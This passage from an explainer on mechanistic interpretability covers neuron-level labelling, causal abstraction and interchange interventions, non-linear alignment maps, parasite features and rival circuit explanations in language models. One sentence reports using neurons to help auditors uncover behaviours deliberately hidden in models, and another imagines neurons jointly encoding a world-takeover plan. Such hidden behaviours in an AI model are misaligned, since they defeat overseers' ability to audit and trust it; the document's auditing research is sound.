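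### What a dictionary of neurons would leave out

Individual neurons in Llama's addition module have recognisable functions. Some work on the circle for 2, others on the circle for 5, and so on. Until recently, many researchers believed that such neurons were unusual. According to the theory of *superposition*, a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. A standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. On this theory, researchers have to separate the concepts first, typically with a sparse autoencoder.

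Cammarata, one of the researchers who had made this neuron famous, rejected that reading in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that cats' faces and car fronts share a V shape, and that most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things have a similar explanation. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Some of the change since earlier studies comes from better tools. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, but now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500.

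*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron adds the name "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once only about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a model usually spreads a fact over many neurons, but these neurons generally stand for related concepts.

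Researchers disagree about how much has changed. Neel Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, and his team first described the clock circuit. He thinks Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. But suppose researchers eventually write a correct entry for every neuron in a model.

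The microprocessor already has such a dictionary. All 3,510 transistors are of one physical type, so the entry "switch" is correct for each of them, but readers learn almost nothing from it about how the chip works. An entry for a neuron can be much more informative, because "adds the name John" connects the neuron with something in the world. The entries for Llama's addition module would include "active for even sums" and "active for sums with a remainder of 4 after division by 5", but a reader would still have to work out that the network combines these conditions to find one number.

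Nanda makes a similar objection in the Hindustan Times report: a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so it has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, in addition to larger groups. Most of these combinations presumably never matter, but we can't identify the ones that do from a list that gives one meaning per neuron.

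Researchers who favour neurons have begun to address this. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, defines a neuron's role by the circuits it belongs to, including what activates it and what uses its output. Given the paper's descriptions of neurons, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate in a passage, when the alternatives were random text. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a Qwen model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so it may be possible to ignore most of the activity at any one time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits directly from neuron to neuron and finds small sets of neurons that carry intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. Work like this could turn the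 dictionary into a wiring diagram with meaningful labels, which Jonas and Kording lacked.

An incomplete dictionary can be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by their descriptions and used those neurons to detect harmful text. They generally did better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

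But even a labelled wiring diagram may not explain why a model's rule works. Models trained on the two countries' identical pneumonia records would have identical diagrams, although asthma protects patients in only one of the countries.

### Where one level ends and the next begins

In a neural network, the same weights determine both the algorithm and how the network carries it out, so the two are harder to separate than a cash register's algorithm and its gears. Researchers therefore disagree about which level a finding belongs to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi look for explanations of a network's mechanisms at the algorithmic and computational levels, and reserve the implementation level for the matrix multiplications and the hardware. Ku and colleagues place circuits and sparse autoencoders at the implementation level, along with the study of neurons in the brain. Llama's circles could belong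 to either the algorithmic or the implementation level.

The clock and pizza circuits raise the same difficulty. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two versions of a search program that follow the same plan but store their data differently, so the circuits would differ only in implementation. Yet if two numbers are almost opposite each other on a circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where a tiny error can change its direction completely. A pizza circuit can get little information from that circle for such a pair, while a clock circuit can add the angles as usual. This difference matters for predicting a network's mistakes, even if a description of how networks add can leave it out.

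So it is better to treat the levels as questions to ask about a network than as layers into which every finding must fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the related argument that people can interpret a network only at some chosen degree of precision, which depends on what they want to do with the explanation.

The computational level is unclear too, at least for language models. Ku and colleagues identify it with the training objective, which is mainly to predict the next word or part of a word. On this view, the problem Llama was trained to solve is predicting text, and addition is a skill that helps with it. This can explain some puzzling errors. When researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if the answer was 29, probably because 30 is more common in writing. A complete description of GPT-4's circuits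 might show how it arrives at the wrong number, but to learn why it favours 30, we would also have to know about its training text.

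## When a network can be said to run an algorithm

A description of any of the three algorithms for adding months (counting, the table or the dial) has what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call *behavioural faithfulness*, because it gives the same outputs as the network. *Explanatory faithfulness* also requires the steps to match. An explanation has it, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts for each layer closely match the network's activations there. If the network uses the dial algorithm, the counting explanation lacks explanatory faithfulness, even though it always gives the right month.

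This definition is hard to apply directly. An algorithm's intermediate value might be the number 14, while a layer of the network has hundreds of activations. We have to decide which activations stand for the 14, and then check that the network uses them the way the algorithm uses the 14.

Philosophers have long had a similar problem with brains and other physical systems. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that early accounts held that a system runs a computation if we can map its states onto the computation's states so that the two change in step. "Triviality arguments" then convinced many philosophers that this requirement was too weak. The paper proposes a stricter relation, *causal abstraction*, under which the system and the computation must also match when somebody interferes with them.

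### Swapping one value

Suppose an algorithm adds x and y to get S, then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), S is 9. In an *interchange intervention*, we run the algorithm on the first input but replace S with its value from the second, so the output is 9 + 3 = 12.

To find out whether a network runs this algorithm, researchers make the matching swap inside it:

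1. They choose the activations that they think stand for S.
2. They run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record those activations.
3. They run it on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite those activations with the recorded ones.
4. They let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the output is 12.

A single success proves little. An algorithm that adds y and z first would also output 12 after a swap of its own intermediate sum, since 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. If the second input is (4, 5, 7) instead, the first algorithm still gives 12 but the other gives 13. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange-intervention accuracy*:

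accuracy = swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree / all swaps tested

For a perfect match, causal abstraction requires that, for every intervention i in the permitted set,

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

where τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables and ω translates the intervention.

A variable in an algorithm may correspond to several neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a tiny network in which one neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, each replacing negative results with zero. Their outputs are equal only when x₁ and x₂ are equal, so together the two neurons represent the variable "these inputs match".

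Neurons can also mix variables. For example, a network could store x + y + 2z in neuron a and z in neuron b, and output a − b. On (1, 2, 3), a is 9 and b is 3; on (4, 5, 6), a is 21 and b is 6. If we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace a with its value from (4, 5, 6), the output is 21 − 3 = 18. Replacing only b gives 9 − 6 = 3. Changing S to 9 should give 9 + 3 = 12, so neither neuron holds S. But a − 2b does, because it equals x + y. If we set a − 2b to 9 and leave b at 3, a becomes 15 and the network outputs 12.

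The function that turns (a, b) into (a − 2b, b) is an *alignment map* (unrelated to aligning AI with human values). It expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, so that each of the algorithm's variables has its own. The map is reversible, so researchers can convert back to the original coordinates after a swap. In practice, nobody knows the right map beforehand, so a method called distributed alignment search trains one to make as many swaps as possible give the algorithm's output.

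Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used this method on the language model GPT-2 small after training it to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, without mistakes. In the first four of its twelve layers, they could swap x, y and z separately. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. In the layers between, swaps of x + y succeeded some of the time, and more often than swaps of y + z or x + z. This is probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it can use x but not z when it processes y.

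One algorithm, which adds all three numbers in a single step, scored 100% in every layer. Its only intermediate value is the answer, so it does not explain how GPT-2 computes the sum. A high score is informative only if the algorithm has steps that could have failed the test.

### What happens if any map is allowed

Pîslar and colleagues used rotations as their alignment maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider what follows if the map can be any reversible function. They prove that some map then makes every swap succeed, provided that five assumptions hold:

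1. We could number all the possible inputs one by one, even if there are infinitely many. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, when their weights are random. They also checked 1,280,000 inputs to a smaller trained network and found no collisions.
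3. In every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations makes the network give that output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task, so it already gives the same outputs as the algorithm.

The fifth assumption limits which algorithms the theorem covers, but it still allows counting, the table, the dial and any number of pointless variations for the month network.

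The proof shows how to build the map. By the second assumption, a layer's activations identify the input, as a serial number would. The map can put this serial number into every new coordinate because there are more real numbers than inputs. The coordinate for S then identifies (4, 5, 6) when we record it, and the spare coordinates identify (1, 2, 3).

After the swap, the coordinates form a combination that no ordinary input produces, so whoever builds the map can choose which activations it translates back into. By the third assumption, some activations make the network output 12, so the builder picks from those. A small enough change to them would still give 12, so there are infinitely many to choose from, more than there are swaps. The builder can therefore use different activations each time, which keeps the map reversible.

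In this construction, the builder adds 9 and 3 and then finds activations that make the network output the result. The network doesn't need to contain anything that adds z to S. The same method works for every other algorithm that gives the right outputs. Ordinary, restricted methods may fit several of these algorithms to a network, but not all of them.

An unrestricted match is therefore uninformative. If a network meets the first four assumptions and gives the right answers, we know in advance that a match exists. Finding one rules out no such network, so the match is a trivial explanation by Günther and colleagues' standard. With unrestricted maps, every such network achieves explanatory faithfulness, which was supposed to be harder to achieve than behavioural faithfulness.

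### Matches with untrained networks

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anybody can find such a map in practice. Sutter and colleagues tried, using reversible neural networks as their maps.

In the equality task, a network receives four short lists of numbers. It must output "true" if the first two lists are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is equal. The natural algorithm makes both comparisons and then compares the results. With rotations, this algorithm matched a trained network much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would suggest that the comparisons happen in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer gave evidence of where the comparisons happen.

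Sutter and colleagues then replaced the trained network with one whose weights were random. The most complex maps still reached over 80% accuracy in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

However, none of Sutter and colleagues' maps scored much above 50% on another algorithm for the task, which starts by copying the first list into its intermediate variable. A map trained on 1,000 swaps scored over 99% on those same swaps, but with 1,280,000 training swaps it never exceeded 55%. The researchers suspect that their maps were too small to represent the complicated function in the proof.

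Sutter and colleagues got more striking results with language models on *indirect object identification*, the task of working out who receives something. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first. If so, the algorithm outputs the second name, and if not, the first. Here Kristi is the giver and is named second, so it outputs "Juana". If we swap in the variable's value from a sentence where the first person is the giver, the algorithm must output "Kristi".

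Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on all four sizes before training, when the weights were random. After training, the maps were less accurate on the two smallest models. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five other versions of the largest model, they failed to find a match for one.

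A language model with random weights can't identify indirect objects, so the map must have supplied the ability. Researchers who saw only the 100% score might have concluded that the model runs the algorithm.

### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The theorem does not apply to these maps because they compute weighted sums of activations and so can't build the lookup table that the proof requires.

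Restricting the search to linear maps makes sense if networks store their variables linearly. But Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they sometimes don't. A failed search could then mean either that the network doesn't use the variable or that it stores the variable in a form a linear map can't detect. The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may miss real variables, while allowing nonlinear maps may let researchers match any algorithm to the network.

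Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. Suppose a network has already stored the total x + y + z in neuron a, which it will output. Neuron b still holds x + y, but no later part of the network uses it. On (1, 2, 3), a is 6 and b is 3. A linear map could use b as the coordinate for S and a − b as the coordinate for z. If we set b to 9, its value for (4, 5, 6), and keep a − b at 3, a has to become 12. The network then outputs 12, and every other swap succeeds too. But overwriting b alone would not change the output, so the swaps succeed only because they also change a.

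Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found the same problem in real language models. A *parasite feature* is a variable that the map creates by joining two unrelated directions in a layer's activations, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. To produce one deliberately, they invented a grammar rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman are". No competent model would follow this rule, but with a linear map they could make a Pythia model favour plural verbs by swapping in the gender of another subject.

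The second case is an algorithm that researchers had taken seriously. When people add 27 and 64 on paper, they carry a one from 7 + 4 = 11 into the tens. If a network does the same, replacing this carry with the zero carry from 18 + 11 should lower its answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work using rotations had failed to find a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B. Maps only slightly more flexible than rotations revealed one, and it controlled the answer well.

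The map relied on two dimensions of the activations. One separated sums with a carry from sums without, and the other, perpendicular to it, raised or lowered the answer by ten. When the researchers removed both, Llama's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random dimensions left it at 99.1%. Llama therefore seems to make little use of these two dimensions. This isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, as Sutter and colleagues point out. Llama might also store a carry non-linearly, or it may not need one, since in Goodfire's account it adds by combining remainders.

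*Parasite Features* also proves that linear maps can create such variables whenever the two directions separate the inputs and outputs clearly enough, and that under stricter conditions so can a rotation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that can't amplify activations. A limit like this should prevent some parasite features, because the map may have to amplify a small difference between inputs before it changes the output. It can't prevent them all, because rotations can create them without amplifying anything.

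### Simpler maps and new inputs

Another option is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. Results for the largest Pythia model, which began to identify indirect objects after about 3,000 training steps, give this some support. A map with eight layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, so its score did not reflect what the model had learned. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later in training, and linear maps came close only when training was complete.

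The complexity needed for a good match thus falls as the model learns, presumably because less of the task is left for the map to compute. If a simple map succeeds on a trained network but fails on a random one, that is some evidence that the trained network runs the algorithm. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a given increase in complexity.

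Researchers had the same debate about *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A complex probe may memorise the answers instead of detecting what the network has stored. Researchers proposed testing probes for memorisation, plotting their accuracy against their complexity, or measuring how briefly they can be described, but never agreed on a solution. The worry applies even to linear alignment maps, some of which scored higher than the network's own accuracy at the task.

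Requiring the map to work on new inputs is more promising. The map in the proof depends on complete information about the network and the inputs, so there is no reason to expect a map learned from a sample of inputs to work on others. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best guides to which maps researchers should allow.

The results of testing a map on new inputs depend heavily on how those inputs differ from the training inputs. In the equality task, the researchers tested their maps on new lists, and untrained networks still passed 80% of the time. In the language task, the new test sentences reused names from the training sentences. When the researchers tested the maps on entirely different names, they could no longer match the algorithm to an untrained model, even with complex maps. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored 100% and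 linear maps did reasonably well.

This is the clearest separation between trained and untrained networks in these experiments, though it comes from one task and one model. It doesn't deal with parasite features, because the carry variable also passed its tests on new sums. To catch those, researchers have to look at how the map works and check whether the network gets worse at the task when they remove the activations the map uses.

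### Different algorithms for different inputs

Most matches are imperfect, even with a sensible map. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether the algorithm is mostly right if 70% of swaps succeed, or whether it could be completely misleading. It may be right for some inputs and wrong for others. By layer 7, for example, GPT-2 might have added x and y for some sums but not yet for others.

Their method therefore divides the inputs into groups and gives each group its own algorithm. Inputs that fit none of the candidates go to the trivial algorithm, which adds everything in one step. The *strength* of the combined explanation is the share of inputs that don't go to the trivial algorithm. Three numbers from 1 to 10 give 1,000 possible inputs, so if 250 go to the trivial algorithm, the strength is 75%. Researchers can always reach perfect accuracy by sending all the inputs there, but the strength is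 then zero.

For three-number addition, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than single algorithms when the required accuracy was 90% or more. The method was also useful in a second task, in which GPT-2 evaluated logical formulas such as "not (x and not y)". When the required accuracy was 100%, single algorithms covered at most about half of the 64 possible inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When it was 80%, single algorithms covered all 64 inputs.

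These gains are probably somewhat inflated. The method chooses the groups by looking at which swaps succeeded, then counts only swaps between inputs in the same group, so some of the accuracy comes from the selection itself. A few of the 64 inputs could also easily fit by luck. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imagined network that adds x and y first when x is 3 or less, and y and z first when x is between 4 and 6. With a rule like this, we could make predictions about sums the method hadn't yet seen, but the method doesn't supply a rule for the groups it found.

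## When several explanations fit the same network

Two researchers can study the same network on the same inputs and reach different explanations that both pass the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data would determine its value. Suppose a score equals (a + b) × income. With enough data we could learn that a + b is 3, but never whether a is 1 or 2, so a + b is identifiable and a isn't.

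In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to explanations of networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity. They call two explanations incompatible if both account for the same behaviour with the same kind of description, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. An account of what the month network computes and an account of how it does so aren't incompatible in this sense, because they answer different questions.

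### Two paths to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain activity that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures, because they didn't correct for the number of tests. The paper describes a very small network that receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Nodes A and B each copy X, and the network outputs 1 if A or B is 1, so its output always equals X.

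Researchers typically find out which nodes produce a network's output by keeping some nodes, setting the rest to 0, and checking whether the output is still right. The first two columns of results below show this test, and the last two show the effect of also forcing a node to 1.

| Nodes kept | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
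| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, A alone, B alone, and the pair all pass. Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that passes, which rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied. No other preference that treats the two nodes alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

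Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 makes the real network output 1. A circuit that contains only B still outputs 0, so it fails. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit that contains only A, leaving only the circuit that contains both. A researcher who had already rejected that circuit for being too large would have missed the correct explanation.

If one candidate explanation is correct on every question, adding interventions can only shrink the set of remaining explanations. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the redundant paths, and some paths may be redundant only for certain inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers report every explanation that passes their tests ("either path is enough"), not just the one they happened to find.

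### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues looked for rival explanations of XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" and combine the results. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to test every possible circuit.

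They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. They found an average of 535.8 ways to do this per circuit, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They listed 56 formulas for XOR, picked two, and searched for neurons that matched each formula's intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings for which every intervention succeeded, including some for each formula. Interventions like those that settled the two-path case were therefore not enough to single out one formula.

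Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

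These totals somewhat exaggerate the problem, since adding a neuron that makes no difference to a valid circuit produces another valid circuit. But the two formulas for XOR both got perfect scores even though they are different algorithms.

Tiny networks might be a special case, so Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternative explanations in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as "France", above the final answer, such as "Paris".

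Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The full group was rarely necessary, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident in its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results. Even if researchers show that one group of neurons can change an answer, another group may be able to do the same.

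### Is there one explanation to find?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that researchers have a single target, the network's *ur-explanation*. They define this as the ideal explanation of the network's behaviour on some range of inputs, in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that it matches this ideal.

They defend the ideal with the *No Miracles Argument*, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam and others have used to defend belief in scientific theories. Physics makes accurate predictions about things nobody has observed before, and this would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the argument twice:

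1. Networks make accurate predictions about new data. This would be a miracle if what they had learned didn't correspond, at least roughly, to real structure in the world. So there is something inside them to explain.
2. Suppose a researcher's explanation accurately predicts a network's activations layer by layer, and the activations behave as expected under interventions. This would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation.

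They conclude that the ur-explanation exists and is unique. Their argument gives some reason to believe it exists, but I don't think it establishes that it is unique. Both formulas for XOR correctly predicted the result of every swap for some mapping, so one formula's success can't show that the other is false.

Part of the dispute is about the word "explanation". Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the ur-explanation is already in the network, whether or not anybody has described it, and consists of the computations the network performs on what it has learned to represent. Méloux and colleagues use "explanation" to mean a researcher's description, consisting of a simpler algorithm and a mapping from the network to that algorithm. One computation can have many such descriptions. In the two-path network, everyone can agree that A and B both copy X and that either can switch on the output. Three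 answers are acceptable only when the question is which nodes are enough to reproduce the output.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best description depends partly on which concepts people already have. This leaves open how much the ur-explanation contains. If it includes every activation and calculation, it is unique, but no better than the complete trace they reject as unilluminating. If it is a short algorithm that people could understand, a network may have more than one, as the XOR network seems to. A stricter test might eliminate all but one candidate, but someone has to find that test for each network.

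*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a position between the two. No explanation is correct for every purpose, but researchers can specify which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The network then determines which explanation does best, and the only remaining question is whether several tie. Even someone who believes the network has one true algorithm has to check for ties before claiming to have found that algorithm.

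### Two analysts, one model

The EU AI Act will require companies to document how their high-risk AI systems work. If a company submits a circuit, we hope a second competent analyst would submit a similar one. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether this happens with GPT-2 small on the task of working out who receives something, and registered the plan before running the main analysis.

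An analyst searching for a circuit has to make many choices. Mahale varied seven of them, including how to score connections, what to put in place of removed connections, how to measure success, and how large a circuit to accept. Every option came from a published implementation. The choice of replacement, for example, can greatly change the result. When Yavuz set 12 neurons in a small Qwen model to zero, the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other questions made almost no difference.

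A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the model the behaviour arises (early, middle or late layers) and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement. The others yielded no circuit that met the analysis's own threshold. Two statements picked at random from the 7,561 disagree 73.2% of the time. With nine possible statements, the highest possible rate is about 89%.

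The most common statement, produced by 41.1% of the settings, credited the early layers and called the circuit distributed. The second most common, produced by 28.5%, credited the late layers and called it sparse. The least demanding standard Mahale considered for official documents was that 80% of the settings should produce the same statement, far more than the 41.1% that did. Standardising how success is measured would help more than standardising any other single choice, but 59.4% of pairs would still disagree.

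Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. Among circuits of the same size, 27.5% of pairs disagreed, compared with 42.3% for randomly chosen circuits, so the search methods do find something about the model. This advantage comes entirely from circuits with 200 connections or fewer. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, random circuits agreed more often than discovered ones, mainly because a random selection of that size touches almost every component and so nearly always produces the same statement.

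The headline figure may also be higher than careful analysts would see. A third of the statements came from circuits with only ten connections, and accuracy ranged from 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for the largest. An analyst could reasonably reject a circuit that does no better than guessing between two names, even if its settings had been published. But more than half of the pairs also disagreed among circuits with 1,000 connections and among those with 2,000.

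The study has one author and covers one model and one task. Of the combinations that produced a statement, 52% used the same one of four measures of success, so that sample is also lopsided. Mahale registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160m but had not carried it out when the paper appeared.

### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits can have different connections and still carry out the same computation, in which case their differences would matter less. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a clear example in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five Pythia models a copying task in which the input contains a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, and the model should continue with D. They varied how common the words were in the training data but kept the task and the search method the same. They ran each search three times, which produced 75 circuits.

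The circuits for rare and common words differed, and those for rare words were larger, which suggested that the models treated the two differently. However, connections found only in one group's circuits usually helped with the other groups too. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that each search probably finds one of many interchangeable circuits. To check that they could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to follow two separate rules and found that they could distinguish the two rules with the same tests.

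Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits were not interchangeable, because they succeeded on different examples. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of the examples, almost exactly what we would expect by chance given their accuracy (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This is convincing for the small circuits. But the largest circuits agreed on 92% of the examples, and their kappa is low because their few mistakes fell on different examples, so they may be interchangeable for many purposes.

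The two studies can both be right, because Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the words and kept the analyst's settings fixed, while Mahale mostly varied the settings. One search method can keep finding equivalent circuits even if another finds something different.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* offers a general definition of equivalence. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. The paper then tests whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is:

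1. Take the first network and alter components that don't belong to its circuit for the task. The result is a variant that should have the same interpretation.
2. Check whether the variant's activations resemble those of the original more closely than those of the second network.
3. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat with many variants.

If the networks share an interpretation, a variant should be closer to its own original about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If it is always closer, the score is 0.

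The researchers first tried this on networks they had built by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm got high scores. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 against one another but only 0.01 against the counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how different two algorithms are. On the task that Mahale used, comparisons between language models from the same family averaged 0.73 or 0.92, while comparisons between GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13. This fits earlier work that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models.

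If the test is reliable, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But they need a circuit before they can create variants by altering the rest of the network, so if several circuits fit, the variants depend on which one they start from. The definition also doesn't reconcile the two formulas for XOR. One network happened to fit both, but another might fit only one, which would mean the formulas aren't equivalent.

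### When rival explanations are good enough

Méloux and colleagues point out that people may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict or control a model. Similarly, physicists can calculate the path of a ball with either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian formulation of classical mechanics, because the two make identical predictions even though they posit different underlying entities.

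This seems right as long as the rival explanations lead to the same predictions about everything their users plan to do. In the two-path network, "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" lead to the same predictions for every ordinary input. But suppose a developer wants to stop the network from ever outputting 1. If she believes that A produces the output, she will delete A and expect to succeed, but the output won't change because B still copies X. Similarly, a company that wanted to correct how GPT-2 chooses between two names would look for the problem in different places depending on which of Mahale's two most common statements it had read.

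Interventions can also settle narrower claims, even when a full explanation isn't unique. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies claims such as "two attention heads are enough to carry the answer". Attention heads are components that move information from one word to another. A set of heads is enough if interchange interventions on it succeed more often than a chosen threshold. The researchers examined five models with the same design as GPT-2 small and the same training recipe, differing only in their random starting points. In each of the five, exactly one pair of the 144 heads was enough, while GPT-2 small itself needed three heads. When the researchers raised the threshold to 95%, some of the five models still needed two heads and others needed three.

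The answer therefore depends on the threshold, but once researchers have fixed it, the claim is either true or false. He and colleagues calculate how many interventions it takes to establish such a claim with a given limit on the risk of error. The number depends on how far the best set of heads is from the threshold, and halving that distance roughly quadruples the number. They tested 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and established 220 of them. An auditor could check claims like these without agreeing with anyone about the model's algorithm, although knowing that two heads are enough doesn't tell her what they compute.

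## Mechanisms and reasons

An auditor may know exactly which components of a model produce an answer without knowing what the model is aiming at. When we ask why a person did something, we usually want to know what she believed and wanted. If she moved her savings to another bank, we learn more from "she thinks her old bank is about to fail" than from a description of her neurons. A *reason explanation* of a model's output likewise cites what the system takes to be true and what it aims at.

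People can have good reasons for an action but do it for other reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but she does so to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. An explanation of why she acted has to mention the company. Similarly, a bank that lists sound grounds for refusing a loan has justified its decision, but it hasn't explained the decision if it refused for other reasons.

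### Two explanations of one chess move

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The network picks a move directly from the current position, without the search program that the full engine adds. In one of the paper's positions, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, where Black has to capture it with a pawn. White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate.

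A reason explanation of the knight move is that Leela aims to win and that, according to its model of the game, the capture allows mate on h4. This explanation lets us predict, without tracing activations, that Leela would probably keep its knight if a black piece guarded h4.

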